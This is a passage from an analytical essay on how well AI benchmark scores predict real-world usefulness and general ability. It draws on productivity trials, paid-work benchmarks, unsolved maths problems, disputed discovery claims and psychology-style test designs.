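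The models might have written acceptable code if they had been given feedback. Each had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. Still, the study shows that, at least for those models, a score of 60% doesn't mean a model can fix 60% of real bugs without help. OpenAI later found broken questions in the same benchmark, which is a separate problem.

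### Are people faster with AI?

A model that can't finish a job by itself may still help someone who can. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

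The best models of that period could complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so most people who followed the scores would have predicted a gain in speed. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) had found such a gain at Google, where 96 engineers worked on a complex task with or without AI. Google's engineers had older AI tools than METR's developers, so better models probably don't explain their better result. The type of task and the developers' knowledge of the code are more likely explanations.

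METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives separate results for the 10 developers who had taken part before and the 47 new ones.

| Trial | Developers | AI tools from | Time per task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 | Summer 2024 | About 21% less (wide interval) |
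| Becker and colleagues, first trial | 16 | Early 2025 | 19% more (2% more to 39% more) |
| Becker and colleagues, returning developers | 10 | Late 2025 | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| Becker and colleagues, new developers | 47 | Late 2025 | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

The last two results probably understate the benefit. According to METR (2026), some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.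 METR calls its data very weak evidence for how much the benefit has grown.

All these trials compare AI with no AI, so they can't show whether a higher-scoring model saves more time than a lower-scoring one, which is what an instrumentalist most needs to know. They do show that a score alone is a poor predictor of how many hours a model will save.

The best-known trial outside software took place in a biology laboratory. Models were already doing well on written biology tests, and many people feared that AI would help amateurs with dangerous experiments. Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks, with 77 using AI models from mid-2025 and 76 using only the internet. Four of those with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI.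 But access to models that did well on written tests clearly didn't make most novices competent at laboratory work.

### From faster coding to finished work

Even when AI does make coding faster, total output may rise by much less, because people who write code also plan, discuss and check their work. METR (2026) uses an economic formula to estimate the effect on a researcher:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

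U is how many times larger total output becomes, β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes the coding. σ measures how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time (β = 0.5) and AI makes it ten times faster (g = 10). If extra code can't make up for other work at all (σ = 0), U is only about 1.8, because the other half of the job takes as long as before. If it can fairly easily (σ = 2), U is 5.5. METR doesn't know which value of σ is right for AI research, so it tries a range.

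He et al. (2026) reported that 802 developers were producing pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline rate. Pull requests are proposed changes that someone still has to review, and counting them doesn't measure how much users gained. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, downloads didn't rise to match. A coding benchmark might therefore predict how much code a team will write much better than it predicts how much useful software the team will produce.

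### Paid jobs as test questions

A benchmark maker can use tasks from paid work instead of exam questions, as OpenAI did with GDPval. It chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which. When the benchmark came out in September 2025, the judges had rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By December, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

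The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

The two results came out about a month apart, and both concern real paid work. Much of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5% comes from the choice of jobs. A typical GDPval task comes with clear instructions and ends in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models are good at producing. Many of the freelance projects need design software and end in a product such as a 3D model or a finished video. Neither set is a random sample of all paid work, so neither percentage is the share of the economy that AI could take over.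 GDPval is more relevant to a company that mostly needs reports, and the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to an animation studio.

Zhu's leaderboard gives GDPval results as Elo ratings, which compare models with each other. One model can therefore rate higher than another even if neither writes reports good enough to send to a client. These launch scores are also more than a year old, so we can't use them to work out how many of the same jobs a current model could do.

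### Do higher-scoring models help more?

The most direct test of the instrumentalist's claim is to randomly assign people different models and compare their results. METR ran a small test of this kind in November 2026, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older, lower-scoring Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes models. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

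This is good evidence that the higher-scoring model was more useful for that task. But anyone can check the result with a stopwatch, which makes the task more like a benchmark item than most jobs are. A comparison of two models also can't show how much more useful a model becomes with each additional benchmark point.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of the company's internal research tasks that its agents could complete on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Benchmark scores also rose over those months, so they correctly indicated the direction of the change.

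Benchmarks predict the level of performance less well. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, yet OpenAI's agents failed on slightly more than half of research tasks about a quarter as long. METR's tasks are tidier, which probably explains part of the difference. Success rates within OpenAI also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

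The evidence is strongest that benchmark scores predict which models are likely to be better, and some of that evidence comes from models released in 2026. The evidence that scores predict how much work a model will complete, or how much time it will save, is much weaker. The trials and the study of maintainers give reasons to distrust such predictions, but they used models from 2025 or earlier, and later models may do better.

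People who use AI every day have some evidence that benchmark scores track useful work, because they try models on problems that no benchmark maker chose. Many would say they don't need a trial to know that each new model scores higher and does more of what they want. But the developers in METR's first trial also had direct experience, and they thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work, since finishing a task faster adds little if the task wasn't worth doing. The 349 technical workers who replied reported a median gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research*, which adds that there are reasons to doubt the size of the gain.

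Guesses from inside AI companies can be far higher. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model sped them up by as much as 12 times. METR called the polls very weak evidence. It also warned that the benchmark index behind its own estimate of Anthropic's progress covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

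Revenue depends less on people's opinions of their own productivity. OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Its models' benchmark scores also rose during that time. Customers would probably not have spent so much more on tools that were no more useful. However, OpenAI also had far more computing capacity to sell in 2025, and employers who worried about falling behind their competitors had a reason to buy AI before they knew what it would do for them. Newer models also tend to use more tokens on each job, which raises the bill even when the result is the same.

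Spending on AI can also rise much faster than its usefulness. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the models surely didn't become 62% more useful in a month. The researchers do seem to value the tools highly. When OpenAI asked them the hypothetical question of what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

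## What other evidence could show general ability?

Work trials and revenue show whether people find a model useful. Researchers can also study its general ability by giving it unsolved problems or open-ended projects, borrowing experiments that psychologists use on babies and animals, or tracing what happens inside the model. All of these can reveal things that a benchmark score can't, but they can also mislead.

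### Problems with no answer to copy

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Mathematics has thousands of these problems, and a solution that experts have sought for decades is hard to dismiss as exam technique.

News of a solution can still be hard to interpret. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao noted that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Companies often don't disclose how many attempts a solution took or what it cost. Outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians helped the model, or how much of the solution was already published.

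That last problem embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025, when one of its managers wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, had listed them as open because he didn't know of a solution.

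Bloom and Epoch AI's Tom Adamczewski have since built a benchmark that avoids most of these difficulties. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026, picking conjectures that seemed especially hard and interesting. A model gets one attempt at each, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models solved none.

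Epoch also let Astra try again with larger budgets, and across all attempts it solved five problems. One, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős thought that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved him wrong by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

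Two solutions against none is a narrow margin, but luck probably doesn't explain it, because Astra solved those two problems in all ten of its attempts at them. The test may underrate models, because Lean's library lacks many standard results and a model with a good argument can run out of money while proving them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that when an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines.

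Epoch AI's running count, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which on 6 October had published 722 manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had expanded this kind of evaluation after its maths benchmarks became saturated.

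When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized the company for not disclosing how many problems it had tried without success. This time OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, about 9% of that number, but this isn't a success rate because a family can contain several results and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

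Nobody yet knows how many of the proofs are correct. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three papers because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that paper, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised another 14. The small number of withdrawals doesn't show that the remaining proofs are correct, because a company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

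Mathematicians still have to confirm that a Lean proof's formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes in its coverage of the August results. It can also be hard to tell what is new. Scientific American reports a complaint that OpenAI's August press release ignored two recent papers that had made progress on one of the problems, although OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit those ideas in their paper.

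A correct solution to a famous problem is also little evidence of the range of a system's abilities. In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which good mathematicians had failed to prove for about sixty years, but EQP could only manipulate equations. OpenAI's model has much more range, with results in number theory, geometry and mathematical physics, but all of them are mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that their benchmark tests whether a model can solve problems, while in much of mathematics the harder part is finding the right question.

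### An enzyme that someone already knew about

Establishing what a model did by itself can be even harder in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching genetic databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. An agent noticed a stretch of DNA that repeated at regular intervals next to the gene for one of these enzymes. The layout resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

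Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. He had also shared unpublished drafts about it with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work, and adds that Anthropic acknowledged the enzyme was already known. The company's claim concerned the repeating pattern beside it.

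Mestre thinks a leak is possible, but in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he suggests it is more plausible that the search involved much more human knowledge and direction than Anthropic implied in its announcement. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

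Who found the system first matters for scientific credit, but it has little to do with Claude's ability. If Claude noticed the pattern without a hint, it did something that took specialists a long time. If people steered it towards the right enzymes, the finding is weaker evidence of ability, even if nobody had seen the pattern before. To find out which happened, outsiders would need the agents' full records and the exact prompts, which Anthropic didn't describe. They could also repeat the search with a model that Mestre had never used.

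The finding is modest so far. Anthropic's laboratory confirmed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules, but its scientists haven't shown that the enzyme is active or what the system does, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). A model that is good at spotting patterns may be much worse at working out what they mean.

### Projects with no set answer

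Most research starts with a vaguer question than an Erdős problem does, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether AI could do this by giving unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

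This kind of study can distinguish the ability to carry out a project from the ability to judge what is worth doing. On a coding benchmark, the agents would get full marks if their programs ran correctly, even if the experiments didn't answer the question.

But two projects is a very small sample, and people who have spent months on their own answer may judge a different one harshly. The study also needs a human comparison, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written code too. A fairer test would mix the agents' reports with reports by new doctoral students on the same questions, without telling the judges who wrote which.

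### The horse that seemed to do sums

Psychologists have long studied babies and animals, which can't explain their own thinking. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell proposes adapting their methods to AI, which she regards as another "alien intelligence". As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from people.

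Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested whether Hans was watching the questioner. He had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, and he blocked the horse's view. Hans was usually right under ordinary conditions but failed almost every time under the new ones. He had learned to stop tapping when the questioner made a tiny involuntary movement. A longer arithmetic test under ordinary conditions would have measured his high score more precisely without showing how he got it.

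To test a language model in the same way, a researcher would write down the rival explanations before collecting any answers, then look for conditions in which those explanations predict different results. Suppose the claim is that a model can keep track of what people know. In a classic test of this, children hear that Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and that Ben then moves them to a cupboard. The children have to say where Anna will look when she comes back.

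"In the drawer" is right, but a model could give that answer without keeping track of what Anna knows. It might have been trained on many such stories and learned always to name the first place. Or it might name the first place unless the story mentions that Anna saw something. Three versions of the story are enough to tell these explanations apart.

| Story | If it tracks what Anna knows | If it always names the first place | If it switches whenever Anna sees something |
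|---|---|---|---|
| Anna goes out, then Ben moves the keys | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Anna watches Ben move the keys, then goes out | Cupboard | Drawer | Cupboard |
| Anna watches Ben move her umbrella and goes out, then he moves the keys | Drawer | Drawer | Cupboard |

All three models would get full marks on a benchmark made up of stories like the first. If the benchmark had equal numbers of all three kinds of story, a model using either shortcut would score 67%. The pattern of its answers would show which shortcut it was using, but the score wouldn't. A researcher would also need many versions of each story with new names and objects, since one right answer could be luck.

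Mirzadeh's team at Apple changed maths problems in a similar way when they added the detail about small kiwis. When researchers state the possible explanations before a test, a failure points to a particular cause. But they can only rule out explanations they have thought of, and a model may be using a fourth rule that happens to fit all three stories. Passing also shows only one ability in one setting. Establishing general ability this way would take a great many experiments, and researchers would have to choose which ones to run.

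### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also try to see how a model reaches its answers. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the total. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the team asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.

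This can show that the model was calculating the sum instead of recalling it, which no list of right answers shows directly. The team also found that one of the same components was active in texts that weren't obviously about arithmetic, such as a journal citation in which the model had to predict the year from the volume number. We would expect a general skill to be reused in such different places. Evidence like this is especially valuable under Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity, which requires that the ability being measured cause the score.

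But knowing how a model did one sum doesn't tell us how good it is at arithmetic. It might use the same method badly on longer numbers, or a different method when the question is in a story. Engineers fully understand how a pocket calculator adds, but the calculator isn't intelligent. Measuring general ability from mechanisms would require a theory of which mechanisms matter and how much each contributes. Researchers also see only part of what happens. The Anthropic team said its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

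### Milestones and side-by-side samples

One simpler way to avoid relying on a score is to name a milestone in advance, such as "an AI system solves an open problem that specialists have worked on for decades, with no human help". A milestone has no scale, so nobody has to argue about whether ten points in 2024 equal ten points in 2026. It also shows readers what a system has done. But it doesn't distinguish a system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one that succeeds every time, and people often disagree afterwards about what the wording meant.

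Another kind of evidence is a side-by-side comparison of two models' answers to the same request. Someone who reads two business plans can see that one addresses a legal problem and the other doesn't, which a rise in benchmark score from 71% to 74% wouldn't show. But whoever picks the samples can make almost any model look good. Choosing requests at random and hiding the models' names helps, although readers may still prefer the longer or more confident answer. Readers also need to know the subject, since most people couldn't tell a correct proof of an Erdős conjecture from one with a sign error.

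Usage data covers millions of requests that no tester chose, and a lawyer who keeps returning to a model for contracts has presumably found it useful. But a firm may tell its staff to use a model, or choose it because it is cheap. People also stop asking a model for things it has failed at, so its weaknesses can disappear from the data.

### Building a case for one claim

These kinds of evidence are more useful when researchers know what they are trying to establish. The psychometrician Michael Kane recommended treating validation as an argument, in which a tester states what a result is supposed to mean and then checks each assumption behind that interpretation. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) applies a similar approach to AI. A modest claim about a model's performance on exam questions needs much less evidence than a claim about its ability to reason.

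The claim "this model can do a junior researcher's job" is too vague to test. One more precise version is that, over three months and with the same instructions and help as a new research assistant, the model produces work that a supervisor accepts at least as often as the assistant's. The next step is to list what would disprove this claim and find a way to check for each item.

| What would defeat the claim | A way to check |
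|---|---|
| The model needs questions with a clear right answer | Give it open-ended projects, and have experts judge the reports without knowing who wrote them |
| It repeats work that already exists | Use questions that nobody has answered |
| People quietly steer it | Record every prompt and correction, and allow the assistant the same help |
| It doesn't notice when its results are wrong | Plant a mistake in the data |
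| It doesn't learn from earlier feedback | Run the trial for the full three months |

On the first point, Kirgis and colleagues' results count against the claim, at least for Opus 4.8. The Erdős benchmark gives good evidence on the second, because no solutions existed for Astra to repeat. Anthropic's enzyme search can't serve as evidence on the third until outsiders know how much direction the agents had. On the fourth, OpenAI's sign error is a reason for caution, since neither the model nor the company caught it before release. None of these examples tests learning over three months.

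The evidence also comes from different models, so nobody can combine it to judge any one of them. For Opus 4.8, it supports the narrower claim that the model can do the engineering for some research projects that others designed. The wider claim could still be true. A newer model might pass all five checks even if nobody has settled what intelligence is.

A claim about general ability would need similar evidence from very different jobs. A model that could do the work of a junior researcher, a paralegal and a bookkeeper would show more range than one that could do only the researcher's work, even if it was slightly worse at research.

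### Are these just more maps?

A defender of benchmarks can rightly answer that all of this evidence is a map too, since Bloom chose the 68 problems, supervisors have their own tastes, and a milestone is a test with one item. Some of these maps are cruder than a good benchmark, and replacing scores with any one of them would only swap one set of faults for another.

Using several kinds of evidence together is better than using one, provided that their faults differ. An old road map may leave out a new bypass, and a satellite photo may have a cloud over the bridge. Someone with both can find the bypass and the bridge. A second copy of the road map would add no information, even though it agreed with the first.

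Several studies can provide much stronger evidence if their errors are unrelated. Suppose someone thinks a claim about a model is as likely to be true as false, and three studies each have an 80% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. One supportive result raises the odds to 4 to 1. If the studies go wrong for unrelated reasons, three supportive results raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If they always go wrong together, for example because the answers to all three had leaked, the odds stay at 4 to 1 after the second and third results.

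Shared faults are easy to miss because they produce agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) discusses tests in which AI agents deal with simulated customers. In one study, changing the program that played the customer changed the agents' success rate by up to nine percentage points. Several judges might agree about how well an agent handled these conversations and all be wrong about how it would do with real people.

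Caban also warns that faults accumulate when one result depends on several steps. If a test loses 30% of its validity in the choice of tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the marking, it keeps only 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Nobody can measure validity that precisely, and Caban presents the formula as a rule of thumb, but it helps explain why one test with many stages may provide weaker evidence than three simple tests that work differently.

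Different kinds of evidence sometimes conflict, which can be more useful than another confirmation. If a model solves famous conjectures but supervisors keep rejecting its research projects, it may be good at answering questions but poor at choosing them. The supervisors may also be judging badly. Researchers can test these explanations by giving the model a question chosen by a good researcher and seeing whether the supervisors then accept its work.
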